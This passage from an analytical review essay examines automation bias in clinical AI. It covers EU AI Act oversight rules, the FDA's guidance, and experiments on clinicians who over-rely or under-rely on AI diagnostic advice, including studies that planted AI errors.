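Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

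These requirements do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2, 2027 as the start date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2, 2028 at the latest.

The Act does more to inform overseers than to give them time. Providers must supply instructions that cover a system's accuracy and known risks, and Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to give its overseers the necessary training, authority and support. A hospital could read "support" as including enough staff, but the Act sets no minimum time for a check and no maximum number of cases per person. For remote biometric identification, two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no equivalent rule for a diagnosis.

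Article 14 also seems to assume that people who know about automation bias can resist it. If radiologists miss errors because they have too many scans to read, knowing about the bias will not give them more time.

The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support gives time more weight, but only in determining which software counts as a medical device. For example, it does not exclude software for urgent decisions. The explanations it asks developers of less urgent software to provide should make checking easier for a clinician with a few minutes to spare. However, the guidance does not require hospitals to provide those minutes, and developers cannot control whether anyone gets to read even a clear explanation.

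### Why people accept poor conditions

Someone who holds the belief view can accept much of this and ask why hospitals and clinicians put up with these conditions. One answer is that they don't expect the machine to make many mistakes. Bainbridge herself wrote that operators will not monitor automation effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time, or watch a display if a failure is very unlikely.

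The same reasoning applies to managers. Suppose a hospital could have a second radiologist read 10,000 scans a year at $20 each, or $200,000 in total, and each error caught would save $10,000. A manager who thinks that one scan in 1,000 contains an error expects to save at most $100,000 and rejects the proposal. If 3% actually do, and the second reading would catch every error, the hospital has given up savings of $3 million. The radiologists are then short of time because of the manager's belief, regardless of their own. AECL made a similar decision when it left hardware safeguards out of the Therac-25 because it trusted the software.

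Belief in infallible machines may even help create the legal penalty. Bernstein told Brown University that the verdicts might reflect a tendency to think that "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". When jurors learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, the share who sided with the patient fell from half to a third, so their expectations of the AI seem to have influenced how they judged the radiologist.

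This reply keeps a role for belief but attributes it to the people who set the terms of the check, rather than the person who checks. That would change the remedy, because telling a nurse the machine's error rate will not help if the hospital's managers are the ones who have it wrong. A simpler, competing explanation is that hospitals save money on staff everywhere, including on wards with no AI. What managers do after they learn the true error rate would help to distinguish the two explanations. If a hospital learned that its software missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and still gave its nurses no more time at the bedside, mistaken belief could not explain why they were short of time.

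## The view that rejecting good advice is the costlier mistake

The first two views treat missed machine errors as the main danger. People who hold the third view worry more about doctors rejecting correct advice. They point out that AI is now often more accurate than the person supervising it, and argue that a hospital which trains its staff to be suspicious of AI may harm more patients than it protects.

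Overruling the AI helps only if the doctor is right more often than the AI in the cases where they disagree. A doctor who is less accurate overall can still pass this test by disagreeing rarely and for good reasons, but it gets harder to pass as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and the doctor corrects a share d of those errors but also overturns a share f of the right answers. If every wrong answer does the same harm, the doctor's review does more good than harm only when

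f < d × e / (1 − e)

Suppose the AI errs 3% of the time and the doctor corrects half of its errors. The review then adds more errors than it removes if the doctor overturns more than about 1.5% of the right answers. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, that limit falls to about 0.5%. These limits don't account for the time the review takes.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists made a similar case long before modern AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human forecasts with those of statistical formulas, and found that the formulas did better. A later analysis of 136 studies on human health and behaviour put the formulas' average advantage at 10%. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed that people so often choose a human forecaster anyway because they lose confidence in a formula faster than in a person after seeing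 each make the same mistake.

In the first of five experiments, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. Before the main task, some saw how a statistical model performed on 15 students, some made 15 forecasts of their own and learned the results, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own, but people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it.

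The same thing happened in the three other experiments that varied what people saw. Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who watched both forecasters saw the model do better, yet those who watched both were among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model every time, but seeing the human's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one experiment.

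Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, object that researchers often cite this work as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, even though participants who had not seen either forecaster perform chose the model more often than the human. In their own first experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight, but some participants believed it came from an algorithm and others from people.

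Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then 152 would score 9 ÷ 20, or 0.45. That was the average when people thought the advice came from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 when they thought it came from other people.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different choices. Logg and colleagues mostly compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from other people, and participants had not seen the algorithm fail. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, which is closer to a doctor's position. People who make forecasts for a living also relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and this made them less accurate.

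Even the people who favoured the algorithm probably gave it too little weight. When advice comes from one random person, it is usually best to average it with one's own guess, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The 163 pounds was the average guess of 415 people, so participants should have given it a weight above 0.5.

These experiments used simple formulas and small bonuses, and are now mainly of historical interest. More recently, *In Praise of Computation* reported preliminary findings that people are about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings.

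### The imperfect automation schema

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, studied the question in a setting closer to medicine, using an online experiment with a simulated X-ray task. Each participant received support that the researchers described as coming from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect at first, then made errors, then became perfect again, so the researchers could follow trust as it formed, fell and recovered. They measured trust through both attitudes and behaviour, and asked participants how reliable they thought the support was.

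Participants trusted the human expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and they ranked the reliability of the three in the same order. Trust fell after the errors and returned once the support was perfect again, and participants forgave the AI about as readily as the humans. If people expected machines to be nearly perfect, trust in the AI should have started above trust in the expert and fallen further after the errors.

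The researchers call this an imperfect automation schema because people seem to assume from the start that AI falls short of a human expert. *Imperfect Automation Schema*, a short dictionary entry by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, defines it as lower trust in AI than in human support, with the same fall and slow recovery after a failure. The novice's position may explain why earlier studies disagreed, since whether people prefer the machine or the human can depend on how skilled they think the human is.

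This result gives the third view some support, since a doctor who would otherwise ask a specialist may start with too little trust in an AI that is just as accurate. But the result counts against Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation, because errors did not damage trust in the AI more than trust in people. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a similar pattern in hiring, where people initially trusted an automated system less than a human but lost less trust in the system than in the human after a biased shortlist. Neither result shows how often people reject advice that is right.

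### How physicians ranked agentic AI

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to count both kinds of mistake. Agentic AI here means a model that can use tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, and shows the physician what it did. In one example, a woman with a racing heart also had poorly controlled asthma. A model without tools recommended adenosine, the standard drug. The agentic version looked up a guideline, found that adenosine was dangerous for someone with asthma, and recommended verapamil.

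Three physicians shared 315 cases from examinations, textbooks and similar sources, all requiring an image. For each case, they ranked three models' answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The models were OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools and the older GPT-4o. Yan and colleagues counted only the first-ranked answer as trusted. They defined over-reliance as ranking a wrong answer first and aversion as ranking a right answer second or third. Aversion corresponds to under-reliance.

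The percentages have different denominators, which can be worked back from the published figures:

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers ranked first | 49 of about 205 (23.9%) | 67 of about 245 (27.4%) |
| Right answers not ranked first | 5 of about 110 (4.6%) | 37 of about 70 (52.9%) |

The fall in under-reliance from 52.9% (37 cases) to 4.6% (five cases) rests on small counts. It also partly reflects the ranking method, which allowed only one answer to come first. If both versions of o3 were right and a physician ranked them first and second, the second was counted as a case of under-reliance even though the physician hadn't rejected it. The version with tools came first more often, so its right answers were counted this way less often. The method also inflated over-reliance, because a physician who disliked all three answers still had to rank one first.

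Over-reliance was nearly the same for both versions, and a difference of 3.5 percentage points on these numbers could easily be chance. Visible evidence also persuaded physicians when the answer was wrong. They preferred the agentic model's reasoning in 265 cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines, but only about 110 of its answers were right. So in at least 155 cases they preferred reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

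The study is a poor test of whether doctors should defer to a more accurate machine. The agentic model, which the researchers queried in June 2025, was right only 34.9% of the time, even though it could list up to five answers per case. Another AI model graded its answers. The physicians ranked answers instead of treating patients, and they did not record their own diagnoses, so we can't tell whether they would have done better.

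### AI alone, and doctor and AI together

The most direct evidence for the third view comes from experiments that compare a person using AI with the same AI working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

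*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that a human and an AI together did better than the stronger of the two by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was stronger, but did worse by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. One plausible reason is that people are better at judging when to take advice on tasks they already do well.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might suggest the problem was fading. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update from the same research group, again found a loss, of 0.35 standard deviations across 171 comparisons, though results varied widely between experiments. The comparison is also demanding, because researchers can pick the better partner after seeing the scores, while a hospital has to choose in advance.

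Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues made one of the most detailed clinical comparisons in *First, do NOHARM* (2025, updated 2026). They gave 101 US physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine six cases each, based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. The physicians wrote a plan for each patient, with no AI for two cases, a chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the other two. An automated grader scored the plans against specialists' ratings of what should and should not be done, and gave more weight to mistakes that could do serious harm.

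Physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but lower than leading models working alone. In the chat records, the AI had often suggested appropriate steps that the physician then left out of the plan. This fits the third view, although part of the gap came from physicians who barely used the AI or didn't use it at all, and so had little or no advice to reject. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case.

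The task suited the AI in some ways. The physicians knew only what was in the text, and the researchers had added missing details, whereas much of the work in a clinic is finding out what is missing. Nobody could examine the patient or look through the rest of the chart. The grader often marked a step as missing if the plan only implied it, so a physician could lose points for not writing down a follow-up visit they would routinely arrange. Most of the cases were puzzling but not urgent, so they are weak evidence about hospital wards.

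*RareLens* (2026) reports the same ordering for rare diseases. Physicians did substantially better with the model's help, but not as well as the model alone.

Studies of medical images show more clearly what happens when the doctor and the AI disagree. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with the AI's recommendation. They initially disagreed with it 499 times:

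| After disagreeing with the AI | Cases | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepted the recommendation | 395 | 379 | 16 |
| Clinician rejected the recommendation | 104 | 33 | 71 |

At most 71 of these cases were under-reliance, since the AI may also have been wrong in some of them. Wrong advice led a clinician to give up a right answer in at most 13 cases. Even the professors of ear medicine, who rejected the advice more often than the trainees, were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections. Rejecting advice probably caused more errors here than accepting it. However, the clinicians were judging stored images, and nobody recorded how much harm each wrong diagnosis would have done.

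Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School uses the term "automation neglect" for giving AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk in which he described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure, but they gave its results too little weight, and seeing them did not improve their accuracy on average.

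*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of their own. But both readings come from the same image, so if part of the lung is hidden, both may miss the same thing. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not correct this mistake, and could make it worse when both readings are wrong.

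Clinicians and AI may also do better together than either does alone. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a system that looks for a missing connection between the two halves of a fetus's brain. Senior clinicians gave a diagnosis and a confidence score, and a formula averaged that score with the AI's. The combination was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the clinicians alone and 97% for the AI alone. The AI's figure is an average across several datasets, so the comparison is rough. The formula also meant that the clinicians didn't have to decide whether to accept the AI's advice, a decision that seems to cause much of the trouble.

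### What average accuracy leaves out

Supporters of human checking can accept that AI often scores higher than doctors and still reject the conclusion. An average score counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary blood test as one error each, unless the researchers weight them. If an error by the AI does ten times as much harm as a doctor's mistaken reversal, the limit in the earlier calculation rises tenfold. With an AI that errs 1% of the time and a doctor who corrects half of its errors, the review is worthwhile if the doctor overturns fewer than about 5% of the right answers, up from 0.5%.

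Wu and colleagues' results show that rare errors can be serious. Following the AI's advice as a complete plan could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of their cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a vital test. These are hard to notice because an incomplete plan can look like a complete one. The percentages come from a set of difficult written cases, so they don't estimate how often patients come to harm.

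The same study gives evidence that physicians could have caught some of these errors. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either alone, so the physicians must have included useful steps that the AI missed. All the models also did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice, and a doctor who knows which details matter may be able to spot that kind of mistake.

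Scepticism can also protect patients when the AI is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students but only 4.3% among qualified radiographers, who trusted the AI less. The radiographers' experience may explain the difference, since they were also better able to recognise wrong feedback.

Defenders of the third view can reply that going without AI also harms patients. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than following any of the AI systems. That is a good reason to give doctors access to AI, but it doesn't show whether they should be able to overrule it. To decide that, a hospital would need a study that follows similar patients with and without doctors having that power, and records how badly each wrong decision hurts them.

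## Whether belief explains why clinicians follow wrong AI advice

In experiments, many clinicians follow wrong advice from an AI system. They may do so because they believe too much in the machine, because the case is hard, because the advice sounds plausible, or because people tend to go along with any advice, including a colleague's. Researchers often take this behavior as a sign of too much belief, but few experiments support that explanation because few can separate belief from the other reasons.

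### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot's influence on diagnosis, which Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference material and, if they wished, advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the chatbot's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

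Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. Participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final choice and for sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025). The group whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%, and the group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the leading diagnosis alone, the groups scored 76.1% and 90.5%, respectively.

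These averages cover all six cases, three of which had planted errors. If scores on the other three stayed the same, scores on the cases with errors must have fallen by about 28 points. Only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

The comparison group also had AI advice, but without added errors, so the trial does not show how the physicians would have done without AI. This matters because wrong advice can lower a score either by misleading the physician or by simply failing to help. Another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives an idea of how much AI can help. Its researchers randomly assigned 60 physicians with AI training to work with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4%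 per case and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points.

If the help was worth as much in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who recognised every planted error and ignored the advice would have gone without help on half of their cases and lost 27.5 points on each. That averages 13.75 points across all their cases, which is almost the whole difference between the groups. Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% in one trial and 71.4% in the other, so the cases, the participants or the marking must have differed, and the close match is partly luck. Still, lost help could account for much of the difference between the groups, even if the planted errors misled hardly anyone.

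The trial is even less informative about belief. Both of its registered outcomes are scores for the answers, and under the registration, a larger gap between the groups counts as a sign of stronger automation bias. The gap would look the same whether the physicians thought ChatGPT was nearly infallible or thought it was fairly good and were short of time. The trial also doesn't show whether the training helped because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group.

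In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information has this effect whatever its source. For example, a doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may also stop looking for the right one. If they are right, the harm found in the trial is not particular to machines. The errors would be no less dangerous, since one faulty program can give the same wrong advice in thousands of consultations.

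### Separating the machine from the advice

To test whether clinicians follow wrong AI advice because of their beliefs about AI, researchers would need to give them the same wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. They would also need a group that gets no advice. Before the task begins, they would have to ask everyone how reliable they think AI is, because people who have just followed a program's advice 20 times may rate it highly to justify having done so.

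Let a be the clinicians' accuracy without advice, h their accuracy with wrong advice labelled as human, and m their accuracy with the same advice labelled as AI. The total loss from wrong AI advice is then

a − m = (a − h) + (h − m)

Suppose clinicians' accuracy is 70% without advice (a), 45% with wrong advice that seems to come from a person (h), and 40% with wrong advice that seems to come from AI (m). Then the wrong advice itself accounts for 25 of the 30 points lost (a − h), and the AI label accounts for the other 5 (h − m). If belief in infallible machines explains why clinicians follow wrong AI advice, h − m should be above zero, and it should be largest among clinicians who expected AI to be nearly perfect before they started.

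Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, came closest to this test. They gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. They attributed all of the advice either to an AI system or to an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered accuracy sharply, but the stated source made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but this did not affect their accuracy.

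The result supports the reply by Zwaan and colleagues but is not decisive. Gaube and colleagues described both the AI and the radiologist as performing on a par with experts, which may have evened out the differences in belief that the test depends on. They also had no group without advice, and they asked participants about their attitudes to AI only after the cases. Those attitudes did not predict who followed wrong advice.

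Physicians' ratings of AI advice also vary between experiments. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, which used the same kind of labels, physicians rated AI advice more highly than human advice. All the advice was correct, so the experiment cannot show whether this preference would have led them to make errors.

No study seems to have fully tested whether belief explains why clinicians follow wrong AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, covers 11 studies that assessed people's attitudes to AI before they used it, but none examined whether those attitudes affected performance. People with negative attitudes were less likely to agree with AI recommendations, which fits this explanation, but someone who agrees less often will also reject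 more good advice.

### Ten correct suggestions

Sánchez describes an earlier mammography experiment, now mainly of historical interest, in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct so that the radiologists would trust the program, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

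| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch and colleagues showed every radiologist the ten correct suggestions, so their study cannot isolate the effect of those suggestions, although it looks like a test of belief. To measure that effect, they would have needed another group that started with poor suggestions or none.

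Ten correct suggestions should not have convinced a careful radiologist that the program was infallible, either. By Laplace's rule of succession, a radiologist who started with no opinion and saw ten correct suggestions would put the chance of an error in the next one at 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%. The actual error rate was 30%. The radiologists may well have underestimated it, but they had good reason to, because the researchers had arranged the cases to make errors seem rarer than they were.

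The ten suggestions also cannot explain why experience mattered so much. All three groups saw them and did about equally well when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced ones. They may have believed in the program less, but they were also better able to spot its wrong suggestions, however much they trusted it.

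Like Qazi and colleagues, Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong advice with right advice, so their figures combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. An eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews more usefully compared wrong advice with no advice. Ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The AI therefore made readers worse at detecting these cancers, although the study was small and its researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

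### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Clinicians in most such experiments never learn during the task that the advice was wrong. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians evidence that the advice was wrong after every patient. The physicians treated imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

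In both experiments, the classification had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In one, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered if they got the drug and 20% if they did not, whatever their label. In the other, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Afterwards the physicians rated, from 0 to 100, how effective the drug was for each kind of patient.

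| | Drug worked | Drug did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| High-sensitivity patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Low-sensitivity patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, high-sensitivity patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, low-sensitivity patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Physicians gave the drug to far more of the patients with the favourable label, and most still thought it worked better for those patients after seeing all 60 outcomes. When the drug did nothing, they also believed it worked.

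Vinas and colleagues had expected physicians who thought the AI more reliable to follow it more closely. In the experiment where the drug worked, physicians rated the AI's reliability at the end, but their ratings did not predict how differently they had treated the two kinds of patient. Neither did their general attitudes to AI, so the researchers left both measures out of the other experiment. They suggest that attitudes people are unaware of might still have affected the results, but they did not measure any.

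The physicians gave the AI an average reliability rating of 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable", which hardly amounts to a belief in infallibility. Yet Vinas and colleagues think the physicians probably assumed the system was validated and free of errors, because nobody had told them otherwise. This is an inference, and the rating, which is the only direct measurement, gives it little support. However, the physicians might have rated the AI higher before they saw any patients.

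The physicians may also have misread evidence that their own decisions had shaped. When the drug worked, they gave it to a larger share of high-sensitivity patients than low-sensitivity patients, so a larger share of the high-sensitivity patients recovered. The averages imply recovery rates of about 65% and 48%. A physician who remembered only each group's recovery rate would conclude that the AI was right.

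To avoid this mistake, the physician had to compare only the patients who got the drug, of whom 70% recovered in both groups. Even that comparison was uncertain, because the average physician treated only about 27 high-sensitivity patients and 17 low-sensitivity ones. With numbers that small, the two recovery rates would differ by more than 14 percentage points about a third of the time by chance. Someone who had good reason to trust the AI at the start could reasonably have kept some of that trust.

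This explanation doesn't work when the drug had no effect, because the same share of both groups recovered whether or not the physician treated them. Vinas and colleagues instead point to an illusion of causality, in which people credit a treatment that is often followed by recovery, even though the patients would have recovered anyway. The average physician saw about 16 high-sensitivity patients recover after treatment, compared with about eight low-sensitivity patients. Physicians also left only six or seven high-sensitivity patients untreated, which made it hard to notice that untreated patients recovered just as often.

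Neither experiment included physicians who got the same classification from a human expert. In 2025, Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern among internet users who were not explicitly told that the classification came from an AI. The comparison is loose because these participants also differed from the physicians in other ways, but it suggests that a wrong classification can mislead people who have no particular reason to think it came from a machine.

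The physicians' behaviour may have been partly sensible, because they knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept this, but argue that the outcomes should at least have changed the physicians' opinion of the drug. They also warn against applying the results directly to real clinics, where doctors know the patient's history and have more options than giving or withholding one drug.

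### What experience changes

Two further studies compare clinicians with different amounts of experience, and both include decisions made without AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed 21 photographs of children's eardrums. They then saw the same photographs in a different order, with probabilities that seemed to come from an AI system. One of the researchers had made these up so that they favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but it fell for the three photographs with wrong advice:

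| Clinical experience | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

The accuracy of the most experienced physicians fell by 20 percentage points with wrong suggestions, more than that of any other group, although Hedman and colleagues write that the suggestions did not mislead them. The researchers base this claim on an index that divides how often clinicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice by how often they kept it, and they treat only values above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people. The most experienced physicians scored 0.9, which means they gave up nine right answers for every ten they kept, or about 47%. The students scored 1.4, or 58%.

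Experience therefore gave some protection, but its main benefit was that doctors were right more often to begin with. The three photographs were also hard. Without AI, participants diagnosed them correctly 41% of the time and the other photographs 67% of the time, so many of them would have struggled to recognise the advice as wrong whatever they thought of AI. The researchers told participants nothing about the system and did not ask how reliable they thought it was.

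The contrast is sharper in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), but it rests on very little data. Twenty-one clinicians each read four children's records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the records, software highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training never made the right decision, while those who had finished training did so 67% of the time.

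These percentages come from four decisions by trainees and six by fully trained clinicians. One different decision would have raised the trainees' score from 0% to 25%. Six of the ten decisions were about a record that contradicted the software, because the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism. The clinicians reported high confidence in their own decisions whether the software was right or wrong. Leroy and colleagues did not measure how strongly the clinicians believed in the software before using it.

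Somewhat better evidence suggests that experience protects against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

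Experience may make a doctor more sceptical of machines, or simply better at diagnosis. Only greater scepticism would support the belief view. None of these studies measured scepticism before the task, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

### Knowing when to change an answer

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, did measure trust, but only after the task. They showed 223 dermatologists 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated how likely each lesion was to be malignant, saw the AI's rating and could then change their own. The AI was wrong about five lesions, and the researchers had truthfully told the dermatologists at the start that it was about 80% accurate.

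In one experiment, dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI relied on it more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. More experienced dermatologists trusted and relied on it less. This is some of the better evidence that attitudes affect what clinicians do, but trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in reliance. Because everyone heard the same figure for the AI's accuracy, the experiment cannot show what difference the figure made.

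The dermatologists rarely changed a diagnosis. They were right only about 63% of the time on their own, so they would probably have done better to follow the AI more often. The Swedish doctors and students changed their answers much more readily:

| | Dermatologists | Swedish doctors and students |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 82 of 569 (14%) | 174 of 322 (54%) |
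| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | 784 of 1,530 (51%) |

Greater faith in AI might explain why the Swedish participants changed their answers much more often than the dermatologists did. The study design probably contributed, because the Swedish participants made a new diagnosis of each photograph, while the dermatologists adjusted a rating they had just given. Wrong advice did not cause all of the changes in Sweden, since participants also abandoned 9% of their right answers when the AI agreed with them.

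Belief explains less well why neither group was more likely to change an answer when the AI was right than when it was wrong. On average, the dermatologists moved their ratings slightly further towards correct advice than towards wrong advice, but seldom far enough to correct a diagnosis. A clinician who becomes more sceptical of AI will change fewer answers, whether the advice is right or wrong. To change the answers that need changing, the clinician has to recognise good advice in the case at hand, and knowing the AI's average error rate helps little with that.

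Clinicians sometimes accept advice that they already doubt. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, on average trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that participants may have accepted these because they seemed plausible, saved effort or were difficult to check. The last two reasons are what the workload and design view would predict.

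### How often the AI was wrong

The share of wrong advice varied widely between these experiments, as did the way researchers dealt with belief:

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Belief in the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | Inferred from scores |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms, after 10 with correct advice | Encouraged in everyone, but not measured |
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 X-rays | Source label varied; attitudes measured afterwards |
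| Leroy and colleagues | 2 of 8 records | Inferred from decisions |
| Küper and colleagues | 5 of 24 images | Same accuracy figure for everyone; trust measured afterwards |
| Hedman and colleagues | 3 of 21 photographs | Inferred from changed answers |
| Vinas and colleagues | Worthless labels for all 60 patients | Measured afterwards in one experiment |

None of these researchers gave only some of their clinicians a reason to expect more of the AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial that came closer. Its researchers told half of the 72 physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmark tests, and those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. But they also saw a colour-coded accuracy rating for each recommendation, which could have warned them about the planted errors whatever they believed about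 ChatGPT in general.

Researchers usually plant errors in experiments at a higher rate than AI systems make them in practice. Sánchez notes that the 30% error rate in the mammography experiment is far higher than the rate of systems in clinical use. Some systems are exceptions, such as the sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases, but a hospital would probably not keep a mammography program that was wrong on every third or fourth image.

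Testing with frequent AI errors exaggerates the total harm. The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was about 60 percentage points lower when the suggestion was wrong. Because the suggestion was wrong in 30% of cases, their overall accuracy fell by about 18 points. If the program were wrong in only 3% of cases and each error had the same effect, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.8 points.

But each error might have a larger effect if errors were rare. A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion every three or four cases has many chances to become suspicious, but may stop looking for errors if they occur in only one case in 33. Parasuraman and colleagues found something similar with consistent automation in their 1993 flight simulation.

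Researchers plant many errors because a lower error rate would require many more cases. Showing each radiologist ten wrong suggestions at a rate of 3% would take about 333 mammograms per person, instead of the 40 that Dratsch and colleagues used. But clinicians are most likely to come to see a machine as infallible over a long run of good advice, and an experiment with six cases, or even 60, gives them little chance to form that belief.

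## What surgical robot and AI device incident reports show

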